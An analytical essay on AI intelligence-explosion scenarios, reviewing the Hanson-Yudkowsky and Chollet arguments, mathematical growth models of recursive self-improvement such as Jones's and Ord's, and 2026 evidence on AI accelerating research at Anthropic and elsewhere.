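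Yudkowsky also asked how much brainpower people gain by working together. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a chess game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Kasparov won in 62 moves. Science also seems to scale badly. The number of scientists grew enormously in the twentieth century, yet Yudkowsky doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. If large groups of people waste most of their brainpower, an AI needs much less computing power to outdo them than their total number of neurons suggests.

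Yudkowsky acknowledged in a later note that the chess example is poor, because Kasparov had been reading the World Team's discussions during the game. The slow progress of science is a real puzzle, but it could easily be evidence against his view. Perhaps discoveries have to come one after another, or get harder as the easy ones run out. In that case a thousand copies of an AI would get in each other's way much as a thousand scientists do. Yudkowsky preferred to blame bureaucracy and other human failings, but admitted that the sociology of science was not his field.

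All our technology came from brains that people could not upgrade, so past economic growth is an unreliable guide to what an upgradable mind would do. But such a mind would lead to an explosion only if upgrades beyond the human level are available and bring large gains. Perhaps humans got most of their advantage over chimpanzees from a single event that cannot be repeated, the arrival of language, which let knowledge build up across generations. Yudkowsky answered that our species is young and unlikely to have passed every important threshold already, especially since we cannot copy a skill from one head to another or edit our own source code. This is a good reason to expect improvement beyond the human level, but weaker support for expecting it within weeks.

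The evidence counts heavily against the fizzle, since intelligence did not need exponentially growing resources to reach the human level. It is much less helpful for deciding between combustion and explosion.

### Hanson's many small improvements

Hanson, Vinge's critic in 1998, argued with Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. ("Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.)

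Hanson also thought that growth might speed up greatly. He thought it had jumped to a faster rate with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and he guessed from the pattern of these jumps that another might make the economy double every week to month, compared with about every fifteen years today. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mostly about whether this would happen across the whole economy, as he expected, or inside one project.

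He began by asking readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to use each round of tools to build the next, and to keep the improvements secret until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson suggested that the nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for people who build tools. Engelbart's team built much of what he described. In 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, decades before most people used them. But the team didn't take over anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to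 see modern software would have helped them much, because building useful tools takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse makes a programmer slightly more productive but not more intelligent, so each improvement contributes very little to the next. That seems a fair answer to the example, but it does not address the thousands of small insights that an AI project would also need, and would have to generate faster than the rest of the world combined.

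Hanson also listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead. A lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks if competitors can see what the leader is doing, share technical standards or buy parts from one another. He accepted that some winners had taken everything. Our form of life, for example, seems to have wiped out all the alternatives on Earth. The winners in farming and industry gained a less lopsided advantage, mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

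I think the crux of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson is leakage, the spread of improvements from one group to others, though they largely agreed about how it works. Yudkowsky argued that the most advanced country does not pull further and further ahead of the rest because its knowledge soon crosses the border. Our ancestors did pull ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements could not cross into the chimpanzee gene pool. He expected AI to be more like the genes. AI designs in 2013 differed so much that an improvement to one would often be useless to another, and a project that found something really powerful would keep it secret. Hanson expected the designs to become more alike and improvements to be traded between them. Yudkowsky gave some ground after seeing chess programs improve faster once their programmers shared code. He also thought that with large enough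 returns none of this would matter, since a lead of a few days could become unbeatable.

Their underlying disagreement was about method. Hanson distrusted theories built on quantities that nobody can measure, and preferred to look at how similar events had turned out. Yudkowsky objected that people disagree about which events are similar. Hanson compared the Singularity with farming, Kurzweil compared it with the progress of computer chips, and one online commenter compared it with prophecies of a new world, none of which has come true. Yudkowsky also thought that an old trend tells you little once its causes change, and that replacing human researchers with faster and better ones would change the cause of nearly every trend in technology. I find Yudkowsky more convincing on the general point, but Hanson at least had four past jumps in growth as evidence, while Yudkowsky had no observations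 of a self-improving AI.

Hanson himself expected software copies of scanned human brains, and his model of the economy let owners make more of these workers but not better ones. Yudkowsky complained that this left out the most interesting part. Hanson replied to a draft of the 2013 paper that leaving something out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible. That is true, but this omission could only make his forecast of growth too low.

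### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, went further than Hanson in a 2017 essay and questioned whether a mind can become much more intelligent by working on itself. He argued that intelligence belongs to a whole situation, which includes a brain, a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems. A human brain put in an octopus at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days. Improving only the brain is therefore like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. People also do most of their thinking with the help of books, mathematics and other people, and these shared resources improve slowly because everyone has to build them together.

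Chollet added that science already improves itself, since its discoveries give scientists better tools, yet it seems to advance steadily even though the effort put into it grows exponentially. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, cite him among the critics who expect hard limits or diminishing returns to prevent a sudden leap.

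Chollet is right that a brilliant mind with nothing to work on achieves little, but a new AI starts with most of what humanity has written down. Yudkowsky had suggested picturing it as an entire fast-thinking civilisation locked in a box with slow internet access, which would put much of its effort into getting better access. Chollet's argument also has trouble explaining why no chimpanzee raised among humans has ever become an engineer. The example shows that differences between brains can matter a great deal even in the same surroundings.

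The objection is strongest where progress depends on experiments. For an AI that does AI research, the surroundings are mostly computers. It has to train models to find out which ideas work, and the supply of chips limits how many it can train.

### Which picture do today's systems resemble?

Neither man foresaw the large language models of 2025 and 2026. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought that AI was mostly a matter of software, and called it pointless to predict AI's arrival from the growth of computing power. Today's leading models need tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and much of their improvement has come from using more of them. Yudkowsky did mention one possible trigger that involved computing power, which was that somebody with money might throw an unprecedented amount of it at algorithms "which don't entirely fail to scale". AI companies have done roughly that, but so far their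 models have improved steadily over years, without a sudden break.

Hanson's view of leakage has held up well. Amodei says the leading American companies are only months apart. Their models share a basic design, the transformer, which was a big enough insight that it might have put one firm far ahead, but researchers at Google published it in 2017 and everyone could use it. Rivals can also copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Yudkowsky correctly expected that relearning things from data would be easier for AIs than exchanging parts of their minds, but relearning turned out to be an effective way to catch up.

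During the 2008 debate, Hanson also praised Cyc, a project whose staff typed everyday knowledge into a database by hand, because he thought a mind's power comes mainly from knowing many things. Entering knowledge by hand failed, but language models do owe much of their ability to the huge amount of text they learn from. However, a single general system now writes software, translates and does mathematics, and its makers improve all these skills together, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

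Yudkowsky thought that molecular nanotechnology was likely to follow very soon after computers alone could predict how proteins fold. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. Turning intelligence into physical power now looks slower than he suggested, although AlphaFold is a specialised program and a superintelligence might do far more with the same knowledge.

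Secrecy could still make the outcome closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. If rivals can't query a model, they can't train on its answers. Ten interviewees gave another reason to keep such models internal, which is that chips used to serve customers aren't available for research. The sample is small and probably not typical, since 182 people had received invitations and some of the 25 came through personal connections. Interviewees from the leading companies were less sceptical of explosive growth than the academics.

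Of the 25 people in the group, 17 expected a gradual path from coding assistants to systems that do research on their own. Yudkowsky had instead predicted that a self-improving AI would either get stuck without outside help or break through quickly, with little in between. For several years, AI systems have been in between, helping people build their successors but unable to do it alone.

A gradual start could still lead to a fast finish. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers how ordinary software improvements could cause an explosion by feeding back into AI research, without needing a sudden jump in ability. So far the AI industry looks most like combustion, with several companies close together, many small improvements, and long waits for chips and training runs. Those waits slow the feedback, as delayed neutrons slow a reactor's chain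 reaction. The industry would start to look like Yudkowsky's explosion if AI systems found large improvements that could go straight into the models already running, without another training run or data centre.

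## Under what conditions does self-improvement run away?

Whether a self-improving AI fizzles or explodes depends on how fast it improves at each level of capability. Let A be the system's capability on some scale, and let dA/dt be the rate at which A rises. The simplest useful equation is

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here k is a constant that sets the pace (unrelated to the k of Fermi's uranium pile), and the power p determines how strongly present capability affects the rate of improvement. If p is 0, a capable system improves no faster than a weak one. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, and if p is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

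Suppose that A starts at 1 and that k is 1 per year. Four values of p then give these results:

| p | A after t years | At 0.5 years | At 0.9 years | At 0.99 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| ½ | (1 + t/2)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 1 | e^t | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | 100 |

The curves are hard to tell apart at first. The third is exponential, and the last is a hyperbola that passes every finite level within the first year.

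The difference comes from how long each doubling takes. After A doubles, the next doubling requires twice as large a rise, but A is growing 2^p times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is exactly 1, they all take the same time. If p is above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor. Their sum is then finite, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1, so A doubles infinitely many times in a finite period, which is called a finite-time singularity.

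The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that just setting p to 2 had this effect. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then showed that any p above 1 does the same. In his units, growth reaches infinity at time 1 when p is 2, at time 10 when p is 1.1, and at time 100 when p is 1.01. Lowering p towards 1 delays the infinity, which disappears only when p reaches 1.

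### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of research that most writers on this subject now adapt to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In Jones's version, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The power λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only 1.68 times as fast if λ is 0.75, because some researchers repeat one another's work. The power β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so growth keeps slowing down. Jones argued that technology had still grown steadily because the number of researchers kept growing.

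AI could supply the researchers itself. Suppose that AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, C, and let A now measure how efficiently the software uses those chips. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

So p = 1 + λ − β, which is greater than 1 when λ > β, or equivalently when λ/β > 1.

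That ratio is the "returns to research effort", r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives both versions of the condition and treats them as equivalent. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use r for the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses r for the exponent called p here. The two numbers pass 1 together but usually differ everywhere else.

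Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson built their 2025 model for Forethought around the ratio. They asked whether software alone could run away, with no new chips, after AI had taken over all the research. They estimate that software research does not sustain its own acceleration while the number of researchers stays fixed, so the additional acceleration has to come from better software supplying more researchers.

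The result also extends beyond software. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews economic models of the same family and finds that they generally produce explosive growth once an economy can use its output to make more workers. An economy can't quickly add human workers this way, but a company can buy more chips and run more copies of an AI.

### Two worked examples

If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.5 and p is 1.25. When efficiency doubles, there are twice as many AI researchers, who make progress 1.68 times as fast. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 1.41. The growth rate therefore ends up 1.19 times as high, and the next doubling takes about 84 per cent as long as the last.

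If the first doubling takes 6 months, the later ones together take less than 32 more months, so the equation reaches infinity after about 38 months. The first ten doublings produce about a thousandfold gain by month 31, and the tenth takes a little over five weeks. The first twenty produce about a millionfold gain by the middle of month 37, and the twentieth takes a week.

If λ falls to 0.4 and β stays the same, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by only 1.32, while ideas become 1.41 times harder to find. Each doubling then takes about 7 per cent longer than the last, so self-improvement does not run away. The first ten doublings would still bring a remarkable thousandfold gain in seven years, but the first twenty would take about 21 years.

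The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but the date of the singularity depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last, and the singularity moves from month 38 to month 90.

Both exponents could also change along the way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds up the strength of every route by which better algorithms lead to further improvement. In the first example, existing ideas contribute 0.5 (1 − β) and the AI researchers contribute 0.75, making 1.25. If the researchers' contribution drops to 0.4, because they are short of chips for experiments or lack a skill that only a few humans have, the total falls to 0.9. The first example then turns into the second partway through, and the growth spurt ends.

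The next section covers estimates of r, which are uncertain enough to fall on both sides of 1. The assumption that λ is at most 1 also might not hold for machines. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected a machine with n times the processing power to do far more than n times the science, because its parts could share all their knowledge, whereas human scientists mostly have to talk to each other.

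### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With a power of A on the right-hand side, any growth faster than exponential has a finite-time singularity. Ord's 2026 paper shows that this is partly a result of choosing a power. He replaces A^p with a general function f(A), so a small increase in A takes a time equal to the size of the increase divided by f(A). The total time for A to reach infinity is therefore the area under the curve 1/f(A) from the starting value of A to infinity. There is a finite-time singularity exactly when that area is finite.

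For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the area is exactly 1. For f(A) = A × log A, it is infinite, even though A × log A eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of A. Under this rule the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows doubly exponentially. If the logarithm doubles every year and A starts at 10, then A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10¹⁶ after four. A's doubling time shrinks towards zero, but A is still finite at every date.

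Only a narrow range of growth laws lies between exponential growth and a finite-time singularity. Squaring the logarithm in A × log A, to give A × (log A)², is enough to produce a singularity. Moravec found the same boundary in 2003. He kept adding logarithms of logarithms, and each addition gave a faster curve that still had no singularity.

Ray Kurzweil thought that the rate of exponential growth itself rises exponentially, because each technology helps to create the next and success attracts more money. He preferred this model to hyperbolic growth and thought the long-run data already supported it. According to *singularity as phase transition* (2011), a blog post on the mathematics of the subject, Kurzweil derives formulas for hyperbolic growth in the appendix to his 2005 book but dismisses them because finite resources can hardly produce infinite knowledge.

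That is a weak reason to reject a formula, since the formula could be accurate for years before resources ran short. Kurzweil's other reason was better, and Ord arrived at it independently. If there are A AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because each learns a little from the others, their total contribution is proportional to A × log A. But a little duplicated effort, or a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find, is enough to push growth below that rate. On this argument alone, doubly exponential growth would be a curiosity, but Ord went further.

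### Why generation time decides the matter

In differential equation models of self-improvement, every improvement, however tiny, immediately starts producing more, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the howl grows louder in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to get back to the microphone. For AI, each cycle includes finding an improvement, building it into a system and putting that system to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term he borrowed from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions.

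If every trip round the improvement loop takes at least some fixed time, no finite-time singularity is possible, however steeply the gains increase. By any given date the system has made only a finite number of trips, each adding a finite amount. The rule f(A) = A², for example, gives a hyperbola when improvement is continuous, but only doubly exponential growth when it comes in equal time steps. Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity, which is a narrow case under continuous improvement, therefore becomes the normal one.

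Ord then lets the generation time vary. Let Tₙ be the time taken by the nth trip, and let ΔAₙ be the amount it adds to A. His Singularity Theorem (the name refers to the mathematical kind of singularity) states that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
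2. The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to more than any finite number. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

The proof has three cases. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many trips finish by any date, so A is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, A never exceeds it. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, all the trips finish by a definite date, and together they raise A past every level.

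Both conditions must hold. The gains don't have to grow. Adding 1 on each trip is enough, and so is adding 1, then ½, then ⅓ and so on, because that sum also eventually passes every finite number. The times must shrink faster than that. If trips last 1 month, ½ month, ⅓ month and so on, their total has no limit, but if the nth trip lasts 1/n^1.01 months, the total is finite.

Ord uses two extreme cases to show how sharp the border is. Working out the numbers also shows how little the border can matter in practice, because anyone living through the two processes would be far more alarmed by the one that never reaches a singularity. In the first case, the nth trip takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the fourth trip takes it to a number with 620 digits, all in just over two months. There is still no singularity, because the trip times have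 no finite total. In the second case, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. A reaches infinity at about month 101, but after 50 months it has gained only about 69 units.

Doubling time depends on both how long a generation takes and how much it multiplies A, so it can shrink while generation time stays constant. Suppose that every generation takes 6 months and that successive generations multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling times are then 6, 3, 1½ and ¾ months. After two years A has grown by a factor of 32,768. It remains finite at every later date because each generation still takes 6 months, even though the halving of the doubling time looks like the approach to a singularity.

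This affects the first worked example, in which the equation reaches infinity at month 38. From about month 22, each doubling must take less than three months, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run can currently take three months or more. A single run could produce more than one doubling, but the smooth curve would no longer describe the progress. For the equation to hold much beyond that point, training runs would have to get shorter as the doubling times do.

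AI systems might shorten the time between generations for a while. Eth and Davidson considered systems that speed up the training of their successors, so that each generation takes less time than the last. Chan and colleagues mention another approach, which is to keep improving the same model after its main training instead of starting again, but they are unsure how far either approach can go.

Some self-improvement loops are already very short. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that feeds a model its instructions and tools, in seconds. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. Ord doubts that the shortest loops could run away alone, because repeatedly rewriting the scaffold without changing the model would soon stop helping. This argument is plausible but rests on judgement, since the theorem shows only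 what would follow if generation times could keep falling.

### Solomonoff's four years

The idea that ever-shorter generations could let machines improve infinitely many times in a finite period goes back to Ray Solomonoff. He worked on the theory of machine learning and had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field. Chalmers's series of generations and the calculation that Yudkowsky liked at seventeen have the same structure. In Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's case, computer speeds double every two years until AI takes over improving computers. The doublings then take 24 months, 12 months, 6 months and so on, so infinitely many are complete within 48 months.

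Now suppose no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a new chip, however clever its designers are.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Finished, with no minimum | Finished, with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | month 24 | month 24 |
| 2nd | 4 times | month 36 | month 36 |
| 3rd | 8 times | month 42 | month 42 |
| 4th | 16 times | month 45 | month 45 |
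| 5th | 32 times | month 46.5 | month 46.5 |
| 6th | 64 times | month 47.25 | month 47.5 |
| 7th | 128 times | month 47.6 | month 48.5 |
| 20th | 1,048,576 times | two minutes before month 48 | month 61.5 |

The two columns are identical for almost four years. At month 48, the process without the minimum becomes infinitely fast, while the one with it is 64 times as fast as when it started. The second process then keeps doubling in speed every month, a further 4,096-fold gain each year. The minimum keeps the speed finite, but few institutions could keep up with it.

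Solomonoff's own equations assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, not two, and that the AI research community grew as people spent money on machines for it. If one year's spending could buy the machine equivalent of all human computer scientists at the starting price, the equations reached infinity after 4.6 years. At a tenth of that spending they took 11 years, and at a hundredth they took 21.5. He did not take infinity literally, calling it "a bit high", but he thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely in the 11-year case.

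*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) examines how much the effect of knowledge on computer speed could weaken before the singularity disappeared. It starts by assuming that each piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a constant number of humans add knowledge at a constant rate, speed grows exponentially, as it did under Moore's law, the long trend of steady doubling in computer chips. If computers add the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, speed in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. If humans and computers both add knowledge, growth shifts smoothly from the first pattern to the second.

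He soon decided that the starting assumption was too strong, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. Under the weaker assumption that speed is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. But if the number of computers also grows in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge and there is a singularity again. A singularity can therefore follow from assumptions weaker than Moore's law, though it still requires feedback without any minimum delay, which all of these equations assume.

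### What is A supposed to measure?

The discussion so far has treated A as a number that can be measured directly. In models built on Jones's equation, A usually stands for efficiency, because that makes it simple to get from better software to more AI researchers. But a process that only improves efficiency produces more and more researchers of the same quality. Ord therefore calls it a labour explosion and regards it as roughly a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Chan and colleagues similarly worry that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to do what one genius can.

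Measuring intelligence directly is harder. People disagree about which abilities should count, and about whether learning quickly from few examples matters more than performing well. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still have to decide how much more intelligent one system is than another.

Chess ratings show why the spacing of a scale matters. Under the usual Elo system, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every ten years, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade. This happens because the Elo rating is a logarithm of those odds. Two people could therefore look at the same games and disagree about whether progress is linear or exponential, and both would be correct.

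So whether progress is "faster than exponential" can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that whether it reaches infinity depends less on the scale. If a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm, so both scales show a finite-time singularity.

That protection fails when one scale has a maximum and the other doesn't. Suppose a system makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in every 1,000, then none. The average number of tasks between mistakes has gone to infinity, but the success rate has gone from 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent to 100 per cent, and a perfect score is not paradoxical. Ord thinks the same applies to the widely quoted "time horizon" of METR, an independent evaluator of AI. It is the length of computer task that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. An AI with an infinite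 time horizon would never fail at tasks of that kind, but it might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas.

Physicists had a similar difficulty with black holes. The equations that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 contain infinities at the edge and at the centre of the hole, and physicists took decades to establish that the one at the edge, unlike the one at the centre, came from the choice of coordinates.

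### Where the growth would level off

A real explosion would run into limits, and Ord distinguishes limits on how high A can go from limits on how fast it can rise.

The limits of intelligence itself set the highest possible ceiling on self-improvement. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, would lose some games that are stacked against it, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Other ceilings are lower. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than some other design. There may not be enough data to teach certain skills. An explosion could also stall early because the first system was missing something. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an explosion would produce an omniscient or perfectly rational system, or that every explosion would end at the same level.

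The standard way to include a ceiling is to subtract a term that starts small:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

This is the logistic equation, and K is the ceiling on A. When A is a tenth of K, the growth rate is still 90 per cent of what it would be without the ceiling. At half of K it is 50 per cent, and at 99 per cent of K it is 1 per cent. The curve is S-shaped, and early measurements would show almost no sign of the ceiling. Expansion into space would not sustain exponential growth for ever either. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that nothing travels faster than light, so the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually overtakes a cube.

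The minimum generation time limits the speed. Once that minimum is reached, A grows linearly if each cycle adds a constant amount. If each cycle multiplies A by a constant factor, which Ord finds quite plausible, A grows exponentially.

Putting the two kinds of limit together, Ord sketches an explosion in phases, numbered from zero:

- *Phase 0:* Humans do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
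- *Phase 1:* AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
- *Phase 2:* Generation times reach their minimum. A grows exponentially again, but at a machine's pace.
- *Phase 3:* A nears its ceiling and levels off.

The Solomonoff example with a one-month minimum passes from phase 1 to phase 2 in month 47. If computers could become at most about a million times faster, they would reach that ceiling just before month 48 without the minimum and in the middle of month 62 with it. Whether the curve has a singularity therefore changes the date by a little over a year. The height of the ceiling and the length of the minimum matter far more to people living through the change.

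### Models of a stretch, not of forever

Almost nobody expects A to reach infinity. The only possible exception Sandberg names is the physicist Frank Tipler, who proposed that a collapsing universe could process infinite information in its final moments. Chan and colleagues say their own equations break down in the limit, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They add that economists have tested such models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates an explosion would involve.

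Some economists have gone further and ruled out in advance any equation that reaches infinity. In two papers that Sandberg discusses, a model of knowledge is plausible only if knowledge has always existed and never becomes infinite, and only exponential growth meets both conditions. Sandberg objects that a simplified model of a complicated process need not hold for all time. It is adequate if it fits for a while and something it leaves out takes over before the date when it predicts infinity. The objection is sound, since a biologist can use exponential growth to describe bacteria in a dish for a few hours, even though the bacteria would outweigh the Earth if the same equation held for all time.

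Human population is the best example of a hyperbola that was useful and then failed. The economist Michael Kremer found that over most of the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which makes p equal to 2. More people had more ideas, which improved technology and made it possible to feed a larger population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to historical estimates and calculated that it would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, when families began to have fewer children, and the date passed last month with a little over eight billion people alive. Nobody could have predicted this change from the curve alone, although it had described thousands of years of growth.

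A finite-time singularity depends on how f(A) behaves however large A becomes, so no measurement over a limited range can confirm or exclude one. Ord shows that a measure of AI could grow by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after and so on indefinitely, yet stay finite at every date, though many people would conclude from the first few months that it was on a hyperbola. He still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. But when p is close to 1, a small measurement error can reverse the forecast, and measurements of intelligence are rough. Generation times are easier to observe, and he suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report theirs, particularly for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

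## Is AI already accelerating its own development?

People who say that AI is now improving itself may mean one of three things. The first is only that AI speeds up AI research, as faster chips did before it. The second is that the speed-up feeds itself, because each better model helps its makers build the next one sooner. The third, which is the only one that amounts to an intelligence explosion, is that this feedback outpaces diminishing returns, so that progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more chips or staff. As of December 2026, there is good evidence that AI speeds up research and some evidence of feedback, but no measurement shows that the feedback outpaces diminishing returns.

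### What the companies count

Most of the numbers come from the AI companies, and Anthropic publishes the most detailed ones. According to the evidence review by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. Chan's colleagues on the review include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its later figure from the company's securities filing.

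The amount of code written is a poor measure of research progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise in the code each Anthropic engineer merged per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The filing put the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. If both figures count the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months, and nobody thinks research sped up nearly that much. When code takes little effort to produce, people produce a lot of code they would not have bothered to write before.

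Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development led by Claude, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The company's own models did the rating, according to *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (2026). A model might overrate work that resembles its own, or miss the human decision that made a task easy. Claude's share of the progress may also be smaller than its share of the work, since people probably hand over routine jobs first. Still, a constant bias in the ratings could not produce a 26-fold rise if the true share had stayed the same, so Claude's role has almost certainly grown a lot.

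Claude's judgement seems to be improving too. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, beat them 64 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share probably started tiny, but chips are scarce, so the increase suggests that OpenAI finds the agents useful. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

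The weakest evidence is what staff say about their own productivity. Anthropic researchers surveyed for the release of Mythos Preview reported about a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises questions about the survey, such as exactly what people were asked and how long they spent answering. METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR has particular reason to distrust such answers because experienced programmers in its 2025 experiment believed they had worked faster with AI tools, when the tools had slowed them down.

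### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models for the analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models, Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

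METR's main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

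The estimated acceleration depends on where the trend line bends. When Anthropic published scores for Mythos Preview, a bend at its model Opus 4.5 made the later slope 1.9 times the earlier one, while a bend one model later, at Opus 4.6, made it 4.3 times. The scores may also have jumped. In a reanalysis on LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the points quite well. A jump alone does not fit, because the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models kept rising afterwards. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says those unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

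When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that either Anthropic understated its earlier scores or it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent doubling is not real.

Another problem is that benchmarks favor tasks with clear answers. METR's estimate covers "well-specified tasks" that a program or a language model can grade, and METR said that messier work might not have sped up as much. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some disagreements about the findings.

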